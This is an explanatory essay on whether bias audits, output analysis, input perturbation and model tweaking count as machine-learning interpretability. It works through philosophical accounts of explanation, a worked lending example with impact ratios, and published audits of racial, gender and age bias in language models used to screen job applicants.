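# Do bias audits, output analysis and model tweaking count as interpretability?

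## What are the disputed practices, and what is the argument about them?

In machine learning, interpretability is the extent to which people can understand how or why a model produces its outputs. Lenders, employers and hospitals use models to score people, and some of the scores have been unfair. *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2021) lists loan approvals, hiring, disease severity scores and face recognition among the applications where AI systems have shown gender and racial bias. Engineers and auditors usually test for such faults by comparing a model's outputs across groups of people, or by changing an input and checking how the output changes. When they find a fault, they alter the model until it behaves better.

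Researchers disagree about whether bias audits, output analysis and model tweaking count as interpretability. On the narrow view, interpretation must explain how or why a model produces its outputs, which these practices don't do. On the broad view, any method that yields useful knowledge about a model may count.

### What a trained model is

A model calculates outputs from inputs, which is close to the definition in the *Glossary* from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. A lender's model might use an applicant's income, years in the current job and postcode to produce a decision to approve or refuse.

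The calculation depends on weights, which are numbers stored in the model. During training, a program runs the model on many examples, such as past loans with a record of who repaid, and adjusts the weights little by little so that the outputs improve (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025). Nobody writes the resulting rule by hand. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

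A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from the layer before it and computes

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the w's are weights, b is a constant that training also sets, and f is a fixed function, for instance one that replaces any negative number with zero. The result, a, is the unit's activation. Suppose a unit has weight 2 on income, weight 1 on job tenure, and b = −4, with income and tenure rescaled to small numbers. An applicant with income 3 and tenure 1 produces an activation of 3. An applicant with income 1 and tenure 1 produces −1, which f turns into 0. The weights stay the same for every applicant, while the activations change with each one. *Weight Oracles* (2026) relies on this difference when it contrasts research on activations, which concerns a model's state during one particular run, with its own method of reading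 the weights directly.

Anyone who has the model can print out all its parameters. But as Kim and Doshi-Velez point out, a complex system may have millions of them, and inspecting them line by line may give no insight at all.

### The four practices

A bias audit is a structured check of whether a system treats groups of people differently. The auditor chooses an attribute such as sex, race or age, collects the model's decisions, calculates a rate for each group (for example, the share approved or the share wrongly refused) and compares the rates. Usually the auditor needs only the outputs and a record of who belongs to which group. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) notes that bias and fairness metrics always measure known attributes, so a gender-bias metric requires data on gender.

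Output analysis is the wider category, covering any study of a model that uses only its inputs and outputs. It includes most bias audits, benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with reference answers) and red-teaming, in which testers search for inputs that produce harmful outputs. Barez and colleagues describe such methods as fast, cheap and easy to scale.

Input perturbation means changing part of an input and recording how the output changes. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, 2018) announced a Google program that lets people do this without writing code. A user can edit one person's record and see how the prediction changes, or have the program find the most similar person who received the opposite prediction. In Wexler's demonstration, a model predicted with 73% confidence that one person earned more than $50,000 a year. The most similar person with the opposite prediction differed slightly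 in age and had a different occupation.

Investigators often perturb inputs to look for spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the answer in the training data but fail when conditions change. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) describes a well-known case in which an image classifier identified wolves by the snow behind them.

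Model tweaking changes the model itself. Engineers may retrain it on different data, remove some of its parts, edit particular weights, or alter activations while it runs. They can retrain a model without knowing how it works inside, but when they edit a particular weight, they usually start from a guess about what it does. Companies tweak models to improve their behaviour, while a researcher may disable a component to find out whether a particular behaviour depends on it.

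### "Probing" and "post-hoc"

Two common terms each have two meanings, and both cause confusion here.

Wexler's announcement uses "probing" for questions that a person can answer from outside the model, such as how changing a record would affect the prediction and whether the model performs differently for different groups. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) also uses the word for a similar practice in language model research, in which researchers ask a model carefully worded fill-in-the-blank or multiple-choice questions and use the answers to assess the model's knowledge.

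"Probing" also names a technique that requires access to a model's activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines it as training a classifier to predict some property from a model's internal representations. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example. A researcher shows a network pictures of cats and pictures of other things, records the activations, and trains a small separate classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. If the classifier does well, the activations carry information about cats.

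*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) calls the two activities "behavioral probing" and "diagnostic probing". It warns that the classifiers used in diagnostic probing can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model uses it. For example, a classifier might recover an applicant's ethnic group from the activations of a lender's model even though the group makes no difference to the decision. Behavioural probing is among the disputed practices. Diagnostic probing is not output analysis, but it raises a related doubt about how much an investigator has understood.

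"Post-hoc" can mean after training or after a decision. Kim and Doshi-Velez use it for methods that examine an already developed system, and contrast these with models built to be readable from the start, such as a short decision tree. In this sense, a post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's behaviour produced by a separate method.

Lawyers care more about the moment of decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, separate explanations given *ex ante*, before a decision, from those given *ex post*, after it. Their example is credit scoring. Before scoring anyone, the provider can describe the system's general logic, including the kinds of data it uses. Only afterwards can the provider tell an applicant which facts about her went into the score and how much each one weighed. Whether an explanation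 comes before or after training is independent of whether it comes before or after a decision. If a lender trains a model, uses a separate method to summarise it, and publishes the summary before the first customer applies, the explanation comes after training but before any decision.

### What an investigator can see

How much people can learn about a model depends partly on what its owner lets them examine. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues took the terms black-, grey- and white-box from security and software testing, and added "outside-the-box" for information about how people built and deployed the system.

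| Access | What the investigator has | Examples of what it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to choose inputs, submit them and study the outputs | Bias audits from outputs, benchmarks, input perturbation |
| Grey-box | Limited internal information as well, such as some activations or the probabilities of possible outputs | Searches for failures that use those probabilities as a guide |
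| White-box | Full access to weights, activations and gradients (which measure how a small change in one number would shift another), and the ability to train the model further | Model tweaking; mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, deployment details, the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to the data or to a design choice |

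Outside-the-box information can accompany any of the other levels. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets an auditor run any process on the model but not copy its parameters.

Papers define levels of access differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has the logs and prompts of a deployed system but no model internals. Casper and colleagues would call this black-box access with some outside-the-box information. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three box levels but treats information about the model and the time allowed for the work as separate matters. Two outside evaluators of one Anthropic model, for example, had less than a week.

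Most outside evaluators of advanced AI have black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). People dispute whether that is enough for a sound audit, but this is a separate question from whether the audit counts as interpretability. The narrow view requires understanding the model, and an auditor may have all its weights and still understand nothing about it.

### A lender with two models

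Suppose a lender's model scores 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B. It approves 300 from group A and 210 from group B, so the approval rates are 60% and 42%, a gap of 18 percentage points.

Now suppose that either of two models could have made these decisions. Model 1 uses only postcode, and Model 2 uses only income and job tenure. Among these applicants, the people who live in the postcodes that Model 1 favours are exactly the people whose income and tenure meet Model 2's requirements, so the models agree on all 1,000 cases. Every statistic that an auditor can compute from the decisions is therefore the same for both. But the explanation for the gap is different. Under Model 1, the gap exists because fewer members of group B live in the favoured postcodes, whereas under Model 2 it exists because fewer of them have the required income and tenure.

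The agreement covers only these 1,000 people. Model 1 would reject an applicant who has a high income and a long time in the same job but lives in a postcode it marks down, while Model 2 would approve the same applicant. A tester with black-box access could invent such an applicant and tell the models apart without looking inside either. Google PAIR, a research group, gives a similar example of two classifiers that sort pictures of cats from dogs. The two perform about equally on a test set of 50 images, and checking whether either one depends on a spurious correlation requires a different set of images.

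Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, make the general point that two models may behave identically while relying on radically different mechanisms, one sound and robust, the other brittle. But if one model is brittle where the other is robust, they must differ on some input, so "identical" can only mean identical on the tests so far. Two networks could also give the same output for every input they could ever receive and still compute it differently, and no study of outputs could tell them apart. The lender's models do not match on every input, and the models in most cases that worry auditors probably don't either.

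### The argument

The case against calling these practices interpretation has two premises and a conclusion.

1. To interpret a model is to give an account of how or why it produces its outputs.
2. Bias audits, other output analysis and input perturbation give only what a model does, and model tweaking only changes what it does.
3. So none of these practices is interpretation.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. In support of premise 1, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes the aim of interpretability research as helping people understand how and why a particular model works, though it also criticises the field for having no agreed meaning of "interpretability". Barez and colleagues similarly define interpretability as work that seeks to find out why a model behaves as it does and what it has learned, and they contrast this with merely watching outputs.

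The same survey supports much of premise 2. It states that behavioural evaluations "assess what models do without explaining how", and that showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind it. Lee and colleagues observe that benchmarks may show when a model fails but do not explain why. Kim and Doshi-Velez distinguish measuring outcomes from interpretability methods because measuring outcomes does not require anyone to understand the model. They see this partly as an advantage, since such monitoring can detect many small disparities in loan decisions that a person studying the model might miss. A bias audit can therefore be useful even if it does not count as interpretation.

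However, not all of these authors accept the conclusion. Barez and colleagues include behavioural methods in their map of interpretability and define a "behavioural interpretability" that treats the model as a black box. Kim and Doshi-Velez count several ways of inspecting a model's outputs as interpretability methods.

The argument for the narrow view needs both premises, so a defender of the broad view has to reject only one. They can start by questioning the word "how" in premise 1, which may refer to a mechanism or just to a pattern of behaviour. *The Need for Standardised Explainability* (Benchekroun, Rahimi and colleagues, 2020) uses the behavioural sense. It defines interpretability as understanding how a model behaves, in terms of the relationship between its inputs and outputs. Understanding the part that the model's parameters play in a decision falls under "explainability", a more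 demanding standard. Much output analysis counts as interpretability on that definition, but a bias audit might not, because the paper puts checks for unintended bias under a separate heading, "auditability".

The other reply is to grant premise 1 and reject the "only" in premise 2. Wexler reports that one Google team that tried the What-If Tool discovered that its model was wrongly ignoring an entire feature of the data, and traced the problem to a bug in the code. The team had learned something about what its model used, which looks like at least part of a "why". The same reply applies to model tweaking when a researcher does it as an experiment, because Barez and colleagues themselves require interventions on a model's internals before they call an analysis mechanistic.

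Premise 2 also groups practices that may deserve different verdicts. An audit of the lender's 1,000 decisions gives 60% and 42% whichever model is in use, but editing the postcode on a single application can reverse Model 1's decision and will never affect Model 2's. Someone could therefore accept premise 2 for the audit and reject it for the edit.

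## What would a practice have to deliver to count as interpretation?

Premise 1 defines interpretation as an account of how or why a model produces its outputs. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, point out that whether this definition is right depends on what explanation and understanding are. Philosophers of science have argued about both for decades. Computer scientists and philosophers have proposed several accounts of interpretability. Some would include a good deal of output analysis, and at least one would include none.

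### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word. He found that they meant two broad things. Transparency concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation concerns what people can learn from it beyond its predictions.

Transparency takes three forms. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning, as when a node in a decision tree stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency concerns what can be proved about training. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a single solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks.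 A model can have one of these properties without another. A huge decision tree may be decomposable, but nobody could simulate it, so Lipton denies that trees and linear models are interpretable by nature. A weight can also mislead even when it is easy to read. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has data on old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

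Post-hoc explanations include written justifications, pictures of what a model has learned, lists of similar cases, and maps of the pixels that would most affect the output if they changed. Lipton counts these as interpretations even though they often don't show how the model works. He observes that if humans are interpretable at all, it is in this sense. A doctor can justify a treatment even though nobody can describe the brain processes that led to it. But he warns that such justifications can be false. Admissions officers have credited decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when the real cause was racial or gender discrimination, and a program trained to satisfy its users may produce equally plausible falsehoods. He therefore asks anyone who claims post-hoc interpretability to state an objective and show that the method achieves it.

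So premise 1 is true of transparency and false of post-hoc explanation. Input perturbation seems similar to the pixel maps, since both identify changes to an input that would alter the output. Bias audits are harder to classify. Lipton argues that people ask for interpretations when predictions, and metrics calculated from them, are not enough. He was thinking mainly of accuracy scores, but approval rates of 60% and 42% are also calculated from predictions, so by his reasoning people would still want an interpretation after an audit.

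### Making an explanation easier to understand

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that explanations of neural networks already exist, but people can't understand them. They divide an explanation into three parts: the explanandum (what is explained), the explanans (what explains it), and a process that connects the two, such as deduction. Their main example is an 18-layer network that classifies breast tissue in mammograms. Someone could list every weight in the network, the numbers that encode one mammogram, and the rule that assigns each image to its most probable class. The classification can be deduced from this list, so the list explains it. Adding detail to an explanans may make the explanation harder to follow, but it doesn't make a valid deduction invalid.

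On this account, interpreting such an explanation means producing a more understandable one from it. Erasmus and colleagues call the original explanation the interpretandum and the new one the interpretans.

They illustrate part of the scheme with a network that has learned to return the absolute value of its input, that is, to drop any minus sign. Suppose the network learned this slightly imperfectly and consists of two units whose activations it adds together:

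a₁ = max(0, 0.98x)

a₂ = max(0, −1.01x)

output = a₁ + a₂

For the input −3, the activations are 0 and 3.03, so the output is 3.03. That output is the explanandum, or what needs explaining, and the explanans, or what explains it, consists of the input, the weights and the rule for adding the activations. A person who finds this explanation hard to take in could replace it with something simpler in several ways.

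"The network multiplies positive inputs by 0.98" is a local interpretation because it covers only some of the outputs that the original explanation covered, though it is exactly right about those. "The network multiplies positive inputs by 0.98 and negative inputs by −1.01" is global because it covers all of them. It is also isomorphic, meaning that it gives the same output as the network for every input, in a more familiar form. "The network drops the minus sign" is approximative. It is the easiest of the three to remember, and its error is never more than 2% of the size of the input.

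Erasmus and colleagues suggest measuring the error of an approximation by the squared difference between the network's function f and the simpler function g, added up over the inputs of interest:

∫ (f(x) − g(x))² dx

For inputs between −1 and 1, the description "drops the minus sign" is off by about 0.00017. Real networks can't be described this simply and accurately. Researchers often approximate them with decision trees, which can be made as accurate as desired, but the trees for useful networks tend to be very large. Smaller trees are easier to understand but less accurate.

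Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, produce interpretations that are local and approximate. They take one input, define which other inputs are close to it, and fit a simple model to the network's behaviour on those inputs. In the extreme case, they explain a single decision by naming the features that would have changed it. A tester who edits inputs one at a time can learn much the same thing, so this account seems to count input perturbation as interpretation. The account also requires the interpreter to show how the new explanation relates to the old one, and a tester with black-box access has no list of weights to start from. But LIME also works from queries alone, so the requirement can't be very strict.

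A bias audit fits the scheme badly. The lender's gap of 18 percentage points is an explanandum, a fact that still needs explaining. The audit could count as an explanation if we accept statistical explanations, as Erasmus and colleagues do. On their account, a patient's mutated BRCA1 gene explains her breast cancer because the mutation makes the disease more probable. The lender refused 49% of all its applicants and 58% of those in group B, so membership of group B would help explain why a particular applicant was refused. But this supposed explanation rests on group membership, which neither of the two models that could have made these decisions uses as an input.

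### Showing the mechanism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, exclude explanations of that kind from mechanistic interpretability, which they define as the practice of producing model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable explanations.

A model-level explanation is about the neural network itself, not the product built around it. A chatbot, for example, contains a network that assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, and software that chooses among them, adds prompts and runs tools. Capability tests usually measure the whole product. The condition is mostly historical, since researchers in the field happen to have focused on networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that people deal with products, and that an account of the network alone may not explain what the product does.

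An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist, as far as anyone knows. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes but isn't ontic, because there is no aether. Without this condition, an explanation could match a network's outputs while describing nothing inside it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, over a given range of inputs, to the extent that the values it gives for each layer match the model's activations at that layer. For example, someone might explain the small network above by saying "it squares the input and then takes the square root". For −3, this explanation gives 3, very close to the network's output of 3.03. But its intermediate value is 9, while the network's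 are 0 and 3.03, so it misdescribes how the network reaches its output.

A causal-mechanistic explanation gives every step from cause to effect. For example, a metal rod grows longer when heated because heat makes its atoms vibrate more, which increases the space between them. The law "all metals expand when heated" does not qualify as an explanation because it leaves out these steps. The condition also excludes explanations by purpose ("the heart exists to pump blood") and by correlation. Shark attacks may predict ice cream sales, for instance, because hot weather causes both. Group membership in the lender's case is a correlation of this sort. The condition is there because the researchers want to know the steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, borrowing a phrase from earlier philosophers, say that such explanations explain "why by explaining how". If they are right, the "how or why" in premise 1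 is a single requirement.

A falsifiable explanation is one that evidence could show to be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not defend this condition separately, but they describe interpretability as an empirical science in which researchers make conjectures and try to refute them. No evidence could refute a conjecture that was compatible with every possible result.

Bias audits and input perturbation both fail the causal-mechanistic condition, because neither gives the steps inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also object to relying on behaviour for a practical reason. A model has too many possible inputs to list, so a behavioural account must either leave out large regions of them or generalise roughly across them. In both cases the account may fail on unfamiliar inputs, and they would not trust it where the stakes are high. This is a good reason to want a mechanism, but mechanistic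 accounts have a similar limit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own measure of faithfulness also applies to a particular range of inputs, and a mechanism that researchers have checked on one range may not be the one that matters on another.

Defenders of the narrow view can't simply adopt these conditions, because the conditions define *mechanistic* interpretability, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise other varieties, including post-hoc methods. They attach no value judgement to the label and think it "highly plausible" that some non-mechanistic methods are useful. An audit that fails their conditions is not mechanistic interpretability, but it might still be interpretability of another sort.

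### Saying what would have been different

An explanation can answer "why" without describing a mechanism. For the philosopher James Woodward (1997), an explanation shows how the thing explained would change if the conditions changed. It answers what he calls "what if things had been different" questions. Someone who knows that the switch by the door controls the lamp can explain why the room is dark, even if she knows nothing about the wiring.

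Buijsman (2022) applies this idea to AI in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*. He holds that an explanation consists of a generalisation that shows what would happen in counterfactual cases, which differ from the actual one. A generalisation explains more deeply if it uses more abstract variables, covers more cases or is more accurate.

Much of input perturbation would meet Buijsman's definition of explanation. A postcode edit that reverses one of the lender's decisions is a single counterfactual case. After many such edits, the tester may be able to state a rule without opening the model: it approves everyone from certain postcodes, whatever their income or job tenure. This rule counts as an explanation under the definition because it shows what would have happened to applicants who differed from the real ones.

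A bias audit is harder to count as interpretation, because it compares the outcomes of different people and doesn't show what would have happened to any one of them if something had been different. The gap in approval rates might suggest that a refused applicant from group B would have done better as a member of group A. This is false for both of the lender's possible models, because changing only her group would not change the decision.

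Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, supports part of this. A refused loan applicant may ask which applications close to hers would have succeeded. Although this isn't grammatically a "why" question, he treats it as a request for an explanation because the answer describes the region around her application in which the model gives the same decision. He also lists "black-box explanation", in which someone feeds a model new data and tries to understand its behaviour, as a type of interpretability. But he notes that a question about nearby applications takes the model for granted. The applicant learns what she would have to change, but not whether the lender should have used a different model.

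Erasmus and colleagues object to using Woodward's account here because they think it mixes in a demand that explanations be deep or satisfying, which in their view should not decide whether something is an explanation at all. Another objection is that a trained model is a function, so asking what it would return for another input is asking for another calculation, and it isn't obvious that the answer tells anyone about causes. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* observes that most philosophers approach machine learning with theories of scientific explanation and leave aside the mathematical nature of the models.

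The deeper disagreement is with the mechanists, because questions about changed inputs cannot distinguish two networks that give the same output for every input but compute it differently. This doesn't matter to an applicant who wants to know what would get her a loan, but it matters a great deal to an engineer who wants to know what will happen when she edits a weight. The engineer can instead apply Woodward's question to the inside of the model and ask what the output would be if a particular unit were switched off. Model tweaking, done as an experiment, can answer that. The account therefore covers inner workings but does not require an interpretation to describe them.

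### Studying behaviour and serving a purpose

Some researchers ask for less than Woodward does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) divide interpretability into behavioural, attributional, concept-based and mechanistic approaches. Attributional methods trace a prediction to parts of the input, and concept-based methods look for high-level ideas in a model's activations. The behavioural approach, which Barez and colleagues also recognise, includes perturbation and the comparison of minimal pairs (inputs that differ in a single respect).

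Bereska and Gavves classify behavioural methods as interpretability, which directly contradicts the narrow view, even though they concede that these methods give no insight into a model's internal decision processes and lack causal depth. Their classification is good evidence of how researchers use the word but weak evidence that the narrow view is mistaken, because they are sorting methods in a review and do not argue that behavioural study deserves the name. They compare the field's recent history to psychology's shift from behaviourism, which studied only observable behaviour, to cognitive neuroscience. A defender of the broad view might reply that behaviourism was still psychology, so studying only a model's behaviour can still be interpretability.

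In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, Broniatowski (2021) calls a description of a model's mechanism an explanation rather than an interpretation. An interpretation, in his account, relates the model's output to the system's purpose and to its users' goals and values. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation may be that the car's program detected an irregular flow of fuel, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

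He bases this on psychological research finding that people prefer to make decisions using the simplest version of the information that still makes a useful distinction. If a person's rental application fails, an explanation might give the coefficients of the statistical model, the values for her application, and the threshold that her score missed. An interpretation would be that she looked risky because she had no rental history. She can understand that without knowing about machine learning, and she can see from it what to do next.

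One of Broniatowski's examples is a classifier meant to sort job applicants by merit. If it sorts them by race or age instead, it is a poor classifier because it fails to serve its purpose. An audit that finds large differences between groups is evidence about whether the classifier serves that purpose, even if the audit identifies no mechanism. On this account, an audit could contribute to an interpretation, but the rates alone would not be one, because someone would still have to explain what they mean for the purpose of hiring.

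*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines the two words almost the other way round. Interpretability concerns a model's inner workings and how it reaches its output, and explainability connects these to knowledge of the subject. This definition of interpretability sounds like the narrow view, but it also covers an approximate description of how outputs relate to inputs. The paper says that people can gain some interpretability of an opaque model by testing its response to different levels of noise, which is input perturbation. Careful authors disagree this much about the words, so appealing to standard usage won't settle the dispute.

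### Four tests

It is more useful to ask what a practice delivers. The following four tests combine ideas from the accounts above, though none of these authors proposes them as a set.

- Is the finding about the model? The lender's approval gap depends on who applies as well as on the model. If incomes in group B rose, Model 2 might produce a smaller gap without any change to the model itself. A post-hoc explanation can also fail this test, if it is a plausible story that doesn't match what the model computes.
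- Does it say how or why? The answer might be a mechanism, or it might be a dependence of the kind that Woodward describes. Accuracy is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a guidebook that describes a bird's appearance correctly. Biologists would call this "merely descriptive", because it explains nothing about the species.
- Does it hold for untried inputs? A statement about 1,000 past decisions may be perfectly true and still be no guide to the next applicant.
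- Can its audience understand it? An engineer and a loan applicant may need different accounts of the same decision.

The authors do not answer these questions in so many words, so some entries in the table rest on what their definitions imply.

| Account | About the model? | How or why? | Untried inputs? | Understandable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton, transparency | Yes | Yes, how it works | Yes, if a person can simulate it | Yes |
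| Lipton, post-hoc explanation | Yes, but easy to get wrong | Not necessary | Not necessary | Yes |
| Erasmus and colleagues | Yes | Yes, by any accepted kind of explanation | Not necessary; one case may do | Yes, this is the point of interpreting |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi, mechanistic only | Yes | Yes, step by step | Yes, within a stated range | A goal, not a condition |
| Woodward, as Buijsman applies him | Yes | Yes, what the output depends on | Yes, the more the better | Not a condition |
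| Bereska and Gavves, behavioural | Yes | Not necessary | Not stated | Not stated |
| Broniatowski | Its outputs, in context | Not necessary | Not stated | Yes |

The accounts disagree most about the "how or why" test, which premise 1 turns into a definition. Three of the seven rows omit it. For the other four, the important question is whether it is enough to show that outputs depend on inputs, because input perturbation can show this dependence but not the mechanism behind it.

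The last test can conflict with the others. A complete record of a network's calculation is about the model and shows how it reached its output, but hardly anyone could follow it. The admissions officer's talk of "leadership" is easy to follow but may have nothing to do with the decision. Räz argues that an explanation must be based on fact and understandable to its audience, and that these requirements are in tension because making a complicated model understandable usually means omitting or distorting things. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects approximate explanations of black boxes for that reason, and the philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that defining interpretability is worth the effort. Räz accepts some distortion for the sake of understanding, but he doesn't think the audience alone determines what counts as an explanation. If a refused applicant asks which nearby applications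 would have succeeded, the answer must depend on where the model's cutoff lies, even if she would prefer a different one.

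## What does a bias audit of a model's outputs show?

A bias audit reduces thousands of decisions to a few rates. The rates are easy to calculate, but the auditor has to make several choices first, so two careful auditors can reach different verdicts on the same model.

### From decisions to rates

The auditor chooses which groups to compare, which outcome to count and which decisions to include. Finding out who belongs to which group can be difficult. US law stops lenders from collecting this information, so when Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited an online loan platform for *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, they relied on the platform's estimates. The platform had inferred each borrower's likely race from surname and location, and likely gender from first name.

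The next step is to calculate each group's selection rate, the share of its members who get the favourable outcome. Dividing a group's selection rate by that of the most successful group gives its impact ratio. For the lender's group B, that gives:

impact ratio = (210 ÷ 500) ÷ (300 ÷ 500) = 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70

For hiring, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission looks for a ratio of at least 0.80, as Kusner and Loftus explain in a *Nature* article that appears in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. The lender's ratio would be too low. But any such threshold is partly arbitrary. If the lender had approved 98% of group A and 80% of group B, the gap would still be 18 percentage points, but the ratio would be 0.82, above the threshold.

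The auditor also has to check whether luck could explain the gap. If both groups had the same chance of approval, the gap would be within about 6 percentage points in 95% of samples this size, and would reach 18 points less than once in ten million samples. A smaller sample is less conclusive. With 50 applicants in each group, 30 and 21 approvals would give the same ratio of 0.70, but luck alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time.

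A low ratio may reflect real differences between the applicants, so auditors often compare error rates as well. Suppose 350 people in group A would have repaid a loan and the model refused 70 of them, while 300 people in group B would have repaid and it refused 105. The model wrongly refused 20% of the good borrowers in group A and 35% of those in group B, an error-rate gap of 15 percentage points. In practice, nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so a lender's auditor can seldom calculate this gap directly.

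Equal error rates can also conflict with calibration, which requires that people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. The news organisation ProPublica accused the makers of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend, of racial discrimination because its error rates differed by race. The company replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for each race. Both claims could be true. In another article in Stoyanovich and Wood's reader, Loftus, Russell and colleagues explain that no score can meet both standards except in special cases, such as perfect prediction.

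A useful audit report gives the groups compared, the sample sizes and the measure used, along with the result. Casper and colleagues add that readers need to know what access the auditors had.

### What the lender's ratio leaves open

The impact ratio of 0.70 and the error rates are the same whether the lender used Model 1, which relies on postcode, or Model 2, which relies on income and job tenure. Both models sort these applicants identically, so an auditor couldn't work out which one the lender used, even with every applicant's details.

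So premise 2, that audits show only what a model does, is true of this audit. The example does not prove it for every audit, because real data would rarely match so neatly and some auditors have much more than a list of decisions.

The impact ratio may not even establish that something is wrong. Coots and colleagues point out that a low approval rate may reflect a difference in creditworthiness, which is the only justification that US courts have accepted for disparities in lending. A lender using Model 2 could try to argue that income and tenure predict repayment. A lender using Model 1 would have to argue the same of postcodes, which might be harder. The impact ratio is the same for both lenders, even though they might deserve different verdicts.

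Coots and colleagues compared profits instead. If a lender sets each interest rate to match the borrower's risk, loans to different groups should earn about the same return. In 79,251 loans from 2019, they found an annual return of 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers, against 8.3% to 8.8% on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. Black borrowers and men seem to have received better terms than their risk justified. The platform did aim for higher returns on riskier loans, but this can't explain the lower returns on loans to Black borrowers and men, who were among the riskier groups.

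They then looked for a cause. The platform would not share its risk scores, so they trained their own model on the same kinds of data, without race or gender. Their model underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of lending to women. This is good evidence about why the returns differed, but it comes from a substitute for the platform's model. They could correct the errors by giving the model each borrower's race and gender, which fair-lending law forbids.

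### Audits of language models

Outsiders can audit a commercial product without its maker's help. In 2018, Gender Shades, a project at the MIT Media Lab, tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph and found they did worst on women with darker skin. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, counts it among the audits by journalists and independent researchers that did the most to build public pressure over AI harms.

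Many recent audits test language models as recruiters. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted a method that economists use on human employers. They wrote four pairs of applications for each of about 6,000 real job advertisements, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applications in a pair were identical except for the name, one typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans. Fourteen language models then read each application separately and answered "yes" or "no" to offering the applicant a telephone interview.

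The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. Most pairs revealed nothing about bias, because both applicants got the same answer. In the other 1,396 pairs, the White name alone got a "yes" 953 times and the Black name alone 443 times. If names made no difference, those pairs should have split roughly evenly, with about 698 each. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

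(|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) ≈ 186

A value above 10.8 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. For comparison, an earlier experiment on large US employers found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of White names.

Every model from 2024 or later showed either no clear gap or a gap in favour of Black names, which reached 3.01 points in a small model from Meta. The audit showed that the direction of the bias had changed. Gao and colleagues suggest that this happened because developers changed how they train models to behave well. That may be right, but the audit didn't test it.

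Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested a conjecture of this kind in *Monocultural Biases*. For each of ten models, they compared the base version, which had only learned to predict text, with the version that the developer had trained further to follow instructions. Each test presented a vacancy and two candidates, and the researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, gender or age. The further-trained versions were 3.6% less likely than the base versions to call back older applicants, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten models.

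Bone and colleagues could also test versions of one model family, Olmo, from intermediate stages of training. The age bias grew during supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on examples of good answers. The models' ability to choose candidates whose skills and experience fitted the job also improved most at this stage. Auditing successive versions partly explains the bias by showing when it grew, but it doesn't identify the examples responsible or what changed inside the model.

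They also measured how often different models all rejected the same people, who may not get an interview anywhere if employers use those models. A study of a single model could not reveal this harm. The rate of such exclusion was 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% for the further-trained ones.

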